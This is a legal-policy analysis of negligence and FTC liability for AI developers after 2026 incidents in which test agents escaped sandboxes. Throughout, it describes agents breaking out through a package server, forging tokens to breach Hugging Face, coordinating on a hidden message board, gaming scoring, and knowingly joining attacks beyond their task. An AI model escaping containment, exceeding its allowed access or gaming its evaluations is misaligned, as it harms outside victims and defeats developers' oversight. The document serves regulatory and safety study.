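Clear instructions are still worth requiring because they take little effort to write. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if it had been told clearly which systems were part of the exercise. In an experiment after the July incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even that reduction might leave some risk in a test with tens of thousands of agents, so the duty should require strong isolation even when the instructions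 are good.

### What published standards could add

Published standards could make it harder for a company to claim that it lacked fair notice. The best-known American candidate is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Kierans and colleagues call it a strong foundation but propose six additions based on lessons from nuclear safety. These include ways to record how a company deals with safety problems, and clear roles that prevent it from relying too heavily on automated decisions about risk. All six concern governance and documentation, so an inspector could use them to decide which records to request, but not to determine how many barriers a test needs.

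AISI's account of its own failed test is useful evidence that even specialists can misjudge the risk of open internet access. AISI's free sandbox software is less useful as a legal benchmark, because Frontier Security used it and still left Kimi K3 online. A rule that only required an approved tool would not cover mistakes in setting it up.

According to Thompson Coburn's summary, the EU's AI Act requires developers of certain general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate and reduce those risks, maintain cybersecurity protections and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice accompanies these duties. The Act supports the idea that a developer's responsibility starts before release, but its duties are so general that an inspector would have to interpret much of what they require.

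Developers' own frameworks can be more specific. California requires large developers to adopt frameworks that address evaluations, cybersecurity, internal governance and the danger that a model used internally will get around oversight, but the developers choose most of the details. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders oversees the company's Preparedness Framework and assesses whether its safeguards are adequate.

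OpenAI's plan after the July incident is the most useful source for someone drafting the duty because it includes time limits, two network layers and a capability threshold for monitoring. A plaintiff could cite these measures against a less careful competitor, but the plan describes several controls as still under development, and OpenAI can revise it at any time. The plan shows what one large developer considers feasible, but a court or regulator would still have to decide whether that is enough.

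The White House pledge is much less detailed. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls," an independent outside auditor and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment and give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking.

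That promise is directly relevant to containment, but the published descriptions don't specify a level of isolation, a response time or a standard for the auditor to apply. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding." The text raises the possibility of later making its steps law, and a drafter could use the auditor and board committee to verify compliance with a more detailed duty. A company that publicly promises such controls and does not adopt them might also face a deception claim, as Eli Lilly did over its privacy policy.

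A separate federal framework for vetting models before release cannot serve as a public benchmark because the White House does not plan to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Other companies cannot follow a standard they cannot read, and a court could hardly find that they had fair notice of it.

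### Required processes or required results

A drafter could require testers to follow the steps in the table, or forbid agents from reaching outside systems and let each tester decide how to prevent it. The second approach leaves technical choices to the people who understand the test, and it does not become outdated when a new kind of sandbox appears. After an escape, regulators also would not need to prove which precaution was missing.

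A flat ban on escapes would amount to strict liability, since a company could take every sensible precaution and still violate it. It would also give companies a reason not to look for escapes. Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. Under such a ban, that search would have produced the only evidence against the company.

Required processes let a regulator act before anyone is harmed and are specific enough to put into an order. But companies may complete the paperwork without reducing the risk. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. OpenAI staff investigated the June alert without stopping the run, which is a milder example of the same problem.

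The best choice is to require processes and measure whether they work. A developer would have to show that its sandbox blocks planted escape attempts, that its monitors catch a simulated break-in, and that staff can stop a run within the time limit, even at night. An inspector can observe these results without waiting for a real escape. A real escape would trigger an investigation but would not automatically prove a violation. A company may prepare for the scenarios it expects the inspector to use, so varying them and keeping some secret until the drill would help.

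### One standard for all or a graded duty

A single standard would be easier to understand and would stop companies from arguing about which category they belong in. It would also protect outsiders equally, since it makes no difference to a hospital whether the agent in its network came from a giant company or a small laboratory. But a standard strict enough for the most dangerous agents would make harmless experiments needlessly expensive, and loosening it to suit those experiments would leave dangerous agents poorly contained.

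The Hand formula already produces a graded duty. Suppose a second barrier costs $500,000 a year and would stop nine out of ten escapes. A weak agent has a 1 percent yearly chance of escaping and would do $1 million of damage. The barrier would save an expected 0.9 × 0.01 × $1 million = $9,000 a year, so the formula does not require it. For a stronger agent with a 10 percent chance of escaping and $20 million of likely damage, the same barrier would save $1.8 million a year, and the developer would have a duty to install it.

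Real tests do not come with such figures, so a drafter needs a practical way to sort them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Kierans and colleagues explain. This threshold is easy to apply before a test begins, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the July intrusion as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. The Act also lets regulators consider other factors, including autonomy, which matters for containment, and the number of business users, which is almost no help in judging how dangerous an unreleased model is.

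A better trigger would combine the model's measured abilities with the conditions of the test. A highly capable agent with network tools, no product safeguards and days to work should get the strongest isolation. The same model answering questions without tools may need much less. Because developers measure abilities through tests, the first run of a new model should use isolation suited to a more capable model than the developer expects. Developers could relax the isolation if the results justified it.

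Firm size should count for less in agent testing than in data security. The FTC considers size in data security cases, as it did with GoDaddy. A small company often has fewer records to lose, so a smaller security program may be reasonable. But a small firm can run a model as powerful as a large firm's, and the Hand formula does not include the defendant's wealth.

Small companies have a legitimate complaint about access to the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy that the federal framework was secret. A drafter could help them by publishing model assessments, standard contracts for outside testers and approved drill procedures, and requiring less paperwork for low-risk tests. A small firm that cannot afford to isolate a dangerous agent could rent a secure environment or leave the test to a better-equipped organization.

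## Applying the duty to the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's July test is harder to judge than the other tests that went wrong in 2026. OpenAI had built and tested a sandbox, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. But agents had already broken through the same package server in May and June, and some OpenAI staff knew about it.

Negligence law judges a decision by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The important date is therefore July 7, when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after the server outage. Later events matter mainly for working out how much damage followed and whether a precaution would have prevented it.

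### Was the harm foreseeable?

The case against OpenAI starts with the warnings its staff had before the restart. They had seen unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, and had traced the June 27 alert to ExploitGym. On July 5, according to OpenAI's technical report, they also found a lasting account that agents had created for themselves on the package server, and add-ons that let the agents run commands there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

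The logs contained more warning signs, although OpenAI seems to have pieced much of this together only afterward. On May 8, an agent that could not open some Google Drive links tried to get online through the package server. On May 13, two months before the incident, another agent used a login token that a user had exposed to search for a missing file on Hugging Face, the eventual target.

In its defense, OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events." Some tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and probing had increased during training, but by then OpenAI had better search methods and knew what to look for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence may be hard to prove against AI developers in general, because agents can cause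 harm in ways that are difficult to predict. OpenAI can also point out that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance.

A court might reject that last argument because it would reward a company for keeping its teams apart. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a 1987 case in which a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of a bank knew. That was a criminal case, which a civil court would not have to follow, but failing to pass on a warning can be careless in itself.

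OpenAI's defense is weakest on foreseeability. By July 7, the company had good reason to expect that ExploitGym agents would try to use the package server to reach outside systems again. Foreseeability does not require anyone to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

### Was a better safeguard available?

OpenAI's response shows what it could have done earlier. On July 20, it required all work in that research environment to run inside small virtual machines and at first blocked every outbound connection. It also cut off access to the package server and later removed it from the environment. Federal courts do not admit later repairs as evidence of negligence, but they may admit them as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

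OpenAI could also have monitored the test better. It already used chain-of-thought monitors, mainly on its staff's coding agents, but did not use them on this test. According to Wijk and colleagues, more batches of agents started on July 10 and 11, when agents were already using the new message board. A working monitor would have given staff a reason to hold those batches back.

Some early critics focused on the safeguards that OpenAI had turned off. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, written for the law firm Foley Hoag, Zick (2026) argued that disabling the safety filters and then running the models in an inadequately contained environment "begins to look like a failure to exercise reasonable care." Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, quoted the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off."

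OpenAI was not careless simply for turning off the filters, since they would have spoiled the measurement. But without them, containment depended more on the sandbox and the monitors.

The previously unknown flaw is a more difficult issue because no security update existed for it. OpenAI had also responded to the June break-in. Over July 5 and 6, it removed the agents' shared password from new runs, blocked the routes it knew they had used, limited the requests they could make and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so staff had some reason to believe that the repair had worked.

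Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight GMT on July 8, within about a day of the restart. They had now found separate ways through the same server in May, June and July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted eight vulnerabilities that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI's staff with finding. That count supports OpenAI's claim that JFrog had missed them too. It also suggests that the server was a poor choice for one of the main barriers between hacking agents and the internet.

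Klonick, a law professor, wrote in July that the models "escaped because someone left the door open." OpenAI's technical report, published later, supports only part of that description. OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet, but it mistakenly kept relying on a server with its own route to the internet after agents had taken control of that server. A reasonable developer could have suspected that there would be another flaw without knowing what it was.

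### What would it have cost?

Because there is no published price for stronger isolation, a court could start with the cost of keeping one evaluation offline for longer. Delaying ExploitGym would have held up work on new models, and the court would need to know what depended on the results.

The cost of monitoring is easier to estimate, though only roughly. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate about 1,300 very long transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, monitoring 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. Routine monitoring should cost much less, because the investigators also used the credits to run experiments and study more than 70,000 messages and files, and a live monitor would not need to examine each transcript so closely.

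Kierans and colleagues believe that stricter standards and clearer liability would slow developers down less than people usually claim. But they don't say how much less, and a regulator should not accept their general view in place of a developer's accounts. OpenAI has the relevant figures, so the practical solution is to require it to produce them.

### Could the victims have protected themselves?

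The agents used two flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, which the company has since closed. Over several days, Hugging Face's defenses blocked many attempts to misuse its servers, but nobody reacted, according to the security company Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. The Tech Trenches blog post *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that Hugging Face's monitoring system connected the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call. Some Hugging Face users had also left their login tokens in public view, and the application on Modal that the agents used as a base did not require a login.

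OpenAI could use these facts to argue that it should pay less. A court might assign Hugging Face a share of the loss, as the Second Circuit did with the owner of the *Anna C*. But a victim's poor security does not excuse the developer from containing its agents. Hugging Face did not know that a test was under way, and it faced hundreds of agents working together. It concluded, in a passage Willison quotes, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

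The FTC would ask about consumers instead, and most of Hugging Face's users could not have protected themselves. In one case, an agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account with a token it had forged using Hugging Face's own signing material, so a stronger password would not have helped that user. People who had published their tokens by mistake would have a weaker claim.

OpenAI might also argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses this defense for cases where a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. No outsider tricked the agents here. They were carrying out OpenAI's test, and the sandbox was supposed to prevent a break-in by agents. The Third Circuit rejected a similar argument from Wyndham, even though the hackers in that case were criminals with no connection to the company.

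### What benefits did the test bring?

Hacking evaluations benefit the public because OpenAI uses them to decide what protections a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol needs before release. OpenAI says that all current leading language models sometimes cheat on their tasks, so every major developer faces this difficulty.

This defense is weaker for the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, because only a few staff used that model. Testing it could still show what later products might be able to do, but the benefit to the public was less direct. Hugging Face also bore part of the cost. Zick quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called this "a classic externality," a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders.

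The burden of a safeguard includes only what OpenAI would have failed to learn by adding it, not the value of the whole test.

Better isolation would probably have made the results more reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden string for any task. The agents expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the strings, so they did not simply submit them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so it would have accepted the answers. A score that agents can obtain this way is weak evidence of their ability to hack software.

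### The Hand formula with invented figures

Neither company's main account of the incident gives a dollar figure for the damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. The figures below are invented to show how the formula would work.

Suppose that stronger isolation costs $2 million a year. Without it, the developer has a 10 percent yearly chance of an escape that does $5 million of damage, and with it the chance falls to 2 percent. The expected saving is

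(0.10 − 0.02) × $5 million = $0.4 million.

This is less than $2 million, so the developer does not owe the extra isolation.

Now add a rare disaster, such as an escape that shuts down hospitals, with a loss of $1 billion. Suppose the isolation reduces its yearly chance from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. That saves another

(0.005 − 0.001) × $1 billion = $4 million.

The total saving is now $4.4 million, and the developer owes the isolation.

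The answer depends almost entirely on the chance of the disaster. In the next table, only that chance varies, and isolation is assumed to reduce it by four-fifths in every case.

| Yearly chance of the $1 billion loss without isolation | Total expected saving | Is the $2 million isolation owed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $1.2 million | No |
| 0.2 percent | $2 million | Break-even |
| 0.5 percent | $4.4 million | Yes |

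An annual chance of 0.1 percent means one disaster in a thousand years on average, and 0.5 percent means one in two hundred. No developer has nearly enough experience to tell these rates apart, and models change every few months. Two honest experts could reach opposite verdicts on the same sandbox. This problem would complicate any attempt to show that OpenAI's basic design was unreasonable.

The decision to restart is easier to judge because the earlier break-ins had raised the ordinary risk. Suppose the next run had a 30 percent chance of causing a $5 million loss, and another two weeks' work on the server would have reduced that chance to 5 percent at a cost of $500,000. The expected saving would be 0.25 × $5 million = $1.25 million, so OpenAI would have owed the delay even if no disaster was possible. These figures are also invented, but large changes to them would not alter the conclusion.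 A $500,000 delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the loss by more than 10 percentage points.

The strongest argument that OpenAI breached the duty is therefore that it let the test continue after June 27 and restarted it on July 7 without closing off the server's route to the internet or turning on its existing monitors. OpenAI's best reply is that its staff repaired every weakness they knew about and reasonably believed this was enough. On the public facts, the argument for a breach seems stronger, because repairing known weaknesses is inadequate against agents that keep finding new ones. A judge would still want to know who approved the restart, what they knew about the message board and whether anyone had properly tried to break out of the rebuilt system.

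A written duty would have made the case simpler. The draft in the previous section would have required OpenAI to stop on June 27, when staff learned that agents were communicating through the package server, and to run a new isolation trial before restarting. Without such a duty, OpenAI can argue that nobody had told it what was required. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that security specialists still see open questions about which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

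OpenAI might finally argue that more monitoring would have made no difference, because its staff received an alert in June and let the run continue. A developer should not escape liability by showing that its own staff would have ignored a warning. A similar argument helped the owner of the *Anna C*, but the men who would have ignored its bargee worked for other companies.

### Why Anthropic's case is simpler

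Anthropic's tests did less visible damage than OpenAI's, but they are a clearer breach of the duty. The machines were online by mistake, and someone could have discovered this by trying to open a website from inside the sandbox. Suppose such checks cost $20,000 a year. They would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a $5 million loss by more than 0.4 percentage points, so justifying them would not require estimating the chance of a billion-dollar disaster.

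The check was also well known, since looking for unintended connections is ordinary network security. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argued that the OpenAI incident's lessons about isolation and credentials were older than the technology. Like the tug owner who had not supplied working radios, Anthropic lacked an inexpensive way to learn about a danger.

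Anthropic could say that it had hired a specialist firm, Irregular, and had no warning comparable to OpenAI's alert in June. Hiring Irregular might shift some of the cost to that firm, but Anthropic could easily have checked the connection itself. The lack of a warning would help Anthropic against a charge of ignoring known danger, which is the more serious charge against OpenAI. *Every credential was a read*, by the security company Delinea, reports that Claude got in using techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords, so Anthropic's victims may also bear some responsibility. That would reduce what they could recover, but it would not make Anthropic's failure to check the connection reasonable.

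### Developers' risk assessments as evidence

If the verdict depends on *P* and *L*, a court needs estimates of both. Mukherjee and Chang propose using the AI system's own output, since some systems record confidence scores or warnings that an action may break a rule. They argue that these records can supply the figures the Hand formula needs, and that a developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable if its system had predicted it. They consider such a developer in a weaker position than the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, who lacked the means to receive a warning, because the developer has the warning and ignores it.

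In the July logs, Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. These passages help show that a monitor could have detected the danger, but they do not give the yearly chance of an escape or the cost of the damage. A score for how likely one message is to break a rule is different from *P*, and converting it to *P* would require many assumptions. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that might have produced such scores. A developer that removes more safeguards may therefore leave less of this evidence.

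A developer's written risk assessment is a more promising source because it can cover the whole test. Courts already use internal company documents to show what a manufacturer knew. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California appeals court relied on Ford's cost-benefit analyses of the Pinto's fuel system. If a developer had written that a test carried a 0.5 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, a plaintiff could put those figures into the formula above, and the developer would have to explain why it had not paid for the isolation.

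Developers might then stop writing such things down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies in safety-critical fields have "a perverse incentive to intentionally suppress documentation of dangers" unless the law requires it. As evidence, it quotes a legal advice site that warned companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in a lawsuit. An engineer at OpenAI who follows that advice might mention an odd message board only in conversation, leaving no record for the people who handle the next outage.

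*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recommends making risk assessments mandatory, showing regulators the full version and the public a redacted one, and letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. A developer would then have to report its risks, but it could still give a conveniently low estimate. In the invented example, lowering the estimated chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.1 percent would save the developer $2 million a year. Comparison with competitors would expose some low estimates, because a developer whose estimate was a tenth of everyone else's would have to justify it. But if all the companies wanted to avoid the expense, they might all guess low.

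Courts should treat a high estimate in an honest assessment as evidence of what the developer knew, and then ask what the developer did about it. If they treated it as an admission of carelessness, developers would learn to avoid high estimates. Mukherjee and Chang note that records of following a recognized framework, such as NIST's, could strengthen a developer's defense. A careful assessment followed by suitable precautions should help in the same way.

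For rare disasters, the duty should require developers to give a range and their reasons for it, because nobody knows enough to justify a single figure. A developer that put the chance between 0.1 and 0.5 percent would see that its decision about isolation depends on where in that range the true figure lies. It could then add the isolation, shorten the test or give the agents fewer tools, and record why. A regulator could review that record without deciding which number was right, by asking whether the choice made sense across the whole range and whether the developer revised the range after an event such as the June 27 alert.

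## Whether the FTC can reach systems that have not been released

Based on the public facts, OpenAI probably fell short of reasonable containment in July 2026. But the FTC can bring a case only if Section 5 covers the test. Most of the FTC's security cases have involved a company's own customers or personal data that the company held. An agent under test has no customers, and its victims may never have dealt with its developer.

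Section 5 probably covers a test in which an agent broke into other people's systems. The FTC's authority over a careless test that has not yet hurt anyone is much less certain.

### Is an internal test "in or affecting commerce"?

Section 5 applies to acts or practices "in or affecting commerce." The original 1914 law covered only conduct "in commerce." In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the Supreme Court held that this wording did not cover a candy maker's sales within Illinois, even if they hurt competitors who shipped from other states. Congress added "or affecting" in 1975.

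Under the 1975 wording, a developer has only a weak argument that the FTC cannot reach a test on the developer's own computers because the test is neither a sale nor an offer to the public. Developers run these tests to build products they will sell, and some of the July agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI has a slightly better argument about the research prototype it never meant to release. But those agents entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company with users across the country, which plainly affected commerce.

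The FTC may also be able to act when the victims are abroad. Since 2006, the FTC Act has covered unfair or deceptive practices in foreign commerce if they involve material conduct in the United States or cause reasonably foreseeable injury there. A test conducted in California that damaged a hospital in Australia could therefore be covered.

Section 5 leaves a larger gap because it doesn't cover every tester. It applies to people, partnerships and corporations, but the Act's definition of a corporation includes only those that carry on business for their own profit or their members' profit. A genuine charity usually falls outside that definition, and the FTC could hardly bring a Section 5 case against AISI, which is part of the British government. The duty drafted earlier applies to anyone who runs a test, so it would need another enforcer for some testers.

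### Business victims and strangers

Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), an unfair practice must injure "consumers," a word the Act does not define. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), a federal court in Illinois held that the word could include small businesses and nonprofit organizations. The current FTC also brings cases on behalf of businesses. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer-protection bureau but was giving his own views, cited the agency's lawsuit against Air AI. The FTC accuses the company of taking millions of dollars from small businesses with false claims about growth and earnings.

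The businesses in those cases had paid for something. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents attacked it, and a court might doubt that a company counts as a consumer merely because someone broke into its servers. The FTC could avoid that argument by focusing on Hugging Face's users.

Two appeals courts have protected people who had no dealings with the defendant. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held the operators of a website liable for an unfair practice. The site let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of people who had never used the site. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit upheld a ruling against a website that sold people's phone records without their consent.

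The website's operators in *Neovi* also argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm. The Ninth Circuit replied that creating and delivering unverified checks was itself harmful. That defense would be even weaker for a developer, because the developer launched the agents itself.

If the FTC relies on injury to users, however, it has to show that the injury was substantial, and the cost of Hugging Face's repairs would not be enough by itself. An agent took at least one user's private file, but Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people counts as substantial, but trivial or speculative harm does not. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude reached several hundred rows of a company's data. The FTC would need to find out whose information those rows contained and what harm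 the exposure caused them.

### How likely is "likely"?

A practice can be unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. The Third Circuit accepted this in the Wyndham case. The dispute is over how probable the injury must be.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a practice can count as causing substantial injury if it creates a significant risk of concrete harm. In their 2016 decision against LabMD, the FTC's commissioners said that even a low probability could be enough if the possible injury was large, a test that resembles the Hand formula. The Eleventh Circuit suspended the LabMD order later that year and found this reading of the statute unreasonable, because it did not understand the word "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. Its final decision in 2018 left the question open. The commissioners' reading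 now carries less weight because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies.

This matters for any case about a rare disaster. In the previous section's invented example, the developer had a duty to use the stronger isolation only because of a small chance of disaster. A negligence court could weigh that risk, but a court that shared the Eleventh Circuit's doubts might not let the FTC do so.

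The FTC would do better to rely on smaller, more frequent break-ins. AISI found that agents took unauthorized actions in one of every 12 runs. Not every unauthorized action causes a substantial injury, but this finding is far stronger evidence of likely injury than an expert's guess about a catastrophe.

A court could dismiss an unfairness claim with no known victim, as *FTC v. D-Link Systems* shows. The FTC sued D-Link, which sold routers and internet-connected cameras, over security flaws that intruders could exploit. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone whose sensitive information an intruder had taken. In 2023 a judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava, which sold phone location data, for failing to show a significant enough risk to consumers. The judge allowed an amended complaint to proceed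 in 2024, after the FTC described the dangers in more detail.

A complaint about a careless test that harmed no one would need similar detail. The FTC might show that the agent had a route to the internet, that similar agents had used such routes to attack strangers, and that nobody was monitoring the run. Before 2026 it would have had little evidence of such attacks. It can now cite incidents from several companies, so a developer that skips basic checks would find it harder to call the danger speculative.

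### Broken promises about safe testing

The FTC could avoid most of these problems by bringing a deception case. The injury test in 45(n) applies only to unfair practices, so the FTC would not have to prove that anyone suffered substantial harm or that stronger containment would have been worth the cost. It would have to show that a claim was misleading and material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices.

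Suppose a developer tells customers on its website that it tests agents in a sandbox with no route to the internet, while its security staff know that agents have escaped twice. The FTC could compare that claim with the developer's internal reports. It made a similar comparison in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. As Mufarrige describes the complaint, Workado advertised 98.3 percent accuracy, although in the company's own tests the tool was correct only 53.2 percent of the time on nonacademic writing.

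A deception case can also produce an order about development. The judge who dismissed the unfairness claim against D-Link let the FTC pursue several deception claims over what the company had said about its existing products. In the 2019 settlement, D-Link agreed to plan for likely attacks and test future products for vulnerabilities before release.

Materiality would be the hardest part of a containment case to prove. Mufarrige argues that privacy is often a secondary characteristic of a product, so claims about it may be less likely to affect buyers' choices. How a company isolates an unreleased model seems even more remote from someone's choice of chatbot. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, however, the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. A business that gives a developer's agents access to its computers would also have good reason to care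 how carefully the developer tests those agents.

The timing of a statement also matters. OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" on July 21, after the attack. The FTC could ask whether that description misled customers about the safety of dealing with OpenAI. A promise made before the test would give the FTC a clearer case, especially if customers had seen it in marketing or a contract.

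Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can also enforce commitments like those in the White House pledge if companies break them. This is plausible, but the signatories made their promises to the government, and the FTC would still have to show that the companies misled consumers. That would be easier if a company repeated the pledge in its marketing. A promise to hire an outside auditor is also easier to check than one to maintain "robust internal controls."

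Deception law has little effect on a developer that says nothing. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. The FTC called this silence unfair but not deceptive, because it had not given buyers a misleading impression. A developer could still deceive people with a half-truth, such as advertising its sandbox while concealing a known hole in it. But if it never discusses its tests, the FTC has only an unfairness claim, which is harder to make.

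If the FTC relied on deception alone, developers would therefore have a reason to say less about safety, or to make claims too vague to prove false. State law can reduce that problem. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so they can't stay completely silent.

### The investigation that began in the summer

The FTC has been asking for evidence that could support either theory. It began investigating in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and confirmed the investigation on September 30. A senior official told Reuters that Chairman Andrew Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the attack made the matter more urgent (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The investigation may therefore cover much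 more than containment.

On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the investigation (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The records on incidents and safeguards would help it judge whether the companies' practices were unfair, and it could compare those records with the marketing materials to look for broken promises.

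Curi also reported that the FTC planned to send demands to other AI organizations and to compel top executives to testify. Executives could explain what the documents leave out, such as who approved OpenAI's restart on July 7.

Reports differ on the role of METR, the research group whose staff helped examine the July incident. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as a subject of the investigation, whereas Reuters lists it among the organizations from which the FTC wants information and testimony. Section 5 may not cover METR because it is a nonprofit. But the FTC can demand evidence from anyone who may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice, including an organization it could not sue.

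Disputes about the FTC's authority are unlikely to stop the investigation. A company can ask the commissioners to withdraw or narrow a demand, and if it then refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. In *FTC v. Ken Roberts Co.* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington enforced the FTC's demands against companies that argued other agencies regulated their business. It held that such arguments should normally wait until after the investigation, unless the agency clearly lacks authority. OpenAI could therefore have to hand over its records before any judge decides whether Hugging Face was a consumer.

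### How the Rytr reversal affects a containment case

Less than a year before the investigation became public, the FTC was withdrawing from AI enforcement. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate thousands of realistic customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC called the service unfair and accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering tools that generate reviews. Ferguson, who was a commissioner but not yet chairman, dissented.

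In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation." The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025. It did so on its own initiative, which it had done only once or twice in the previous two decades, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mufarrige said the original complaint had not alleged enough facts to show likely injury and had ignored the obvious benefits of AI. He also objected to condemning a technology because someone might misuse it.

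A containment case would differ from the case against Rytr because the developer runs the agent. The FTC would challenge how OpenAI conducted a test, without claiming that a model capable of hacking is unlawful. It could also point to a completed break-in, whereas the Rytr case depended on what customers might do with the reviews.

The reasoning behind the reversal would still make it very difficult for the FTC to justify a complaint based only on a model's dangerous abilities. If a test hurt nobody, the FTC would need facts showing why injury was likely. In any unfairness complaint, it would also have to consider what the public gains from testing. It could do so by identifying a safeguard, such as an offline check, that would have left the test almost as informative.

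### Policy since the reversal

Skadden concludes that the FTC has largely stopped challenging AI products for what they can do but still pursues false claims about them. If so, the FTC would be more likely to pursue a developer that advertised secure testing than one that said nothing about it. But Skadden wrote this in February 2026, before the break-ins caused actual injuries that the FTC could investigate.

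In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would interpret deception more broadly. Under the proposal, a company could deceive users by steering its AI system toward undisclosed ideological goals. The statement concerns the accuracy of answers and sets no rules for testing, although some news reports and lawyers have called it a framework for AI. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026), the FTC relies on companies' own marketing as evidence that they promised the best answer possible. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* describes the proposal as extending deception law from product claims to how companies design and optimize their models.

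The same reasoning could help the FTC in a containment case. If general marketing about helpful AI implies a promise of accuracy, general marketing about safe AI might imply a promise to test it carefully. But the FTC addresses the statement to companies that "market" AI systems, so it would apply most naturally to developers that already have customers. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. A containment complaint based on an implied promise would face the same objection unless the FTC could show what customers had understood the marketing to promise.

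The proposal should not discourage developers from restraining their agents. Spencer Fane (2026) explains that preventing cyberattacks would not raise concerns under the proposal, although exaggerating a system's reliability could still be deceptive. A developer could therefore train an agent to refuse unauthorized attacks without worrying that the FTC would treat those refusals as hidden steering.

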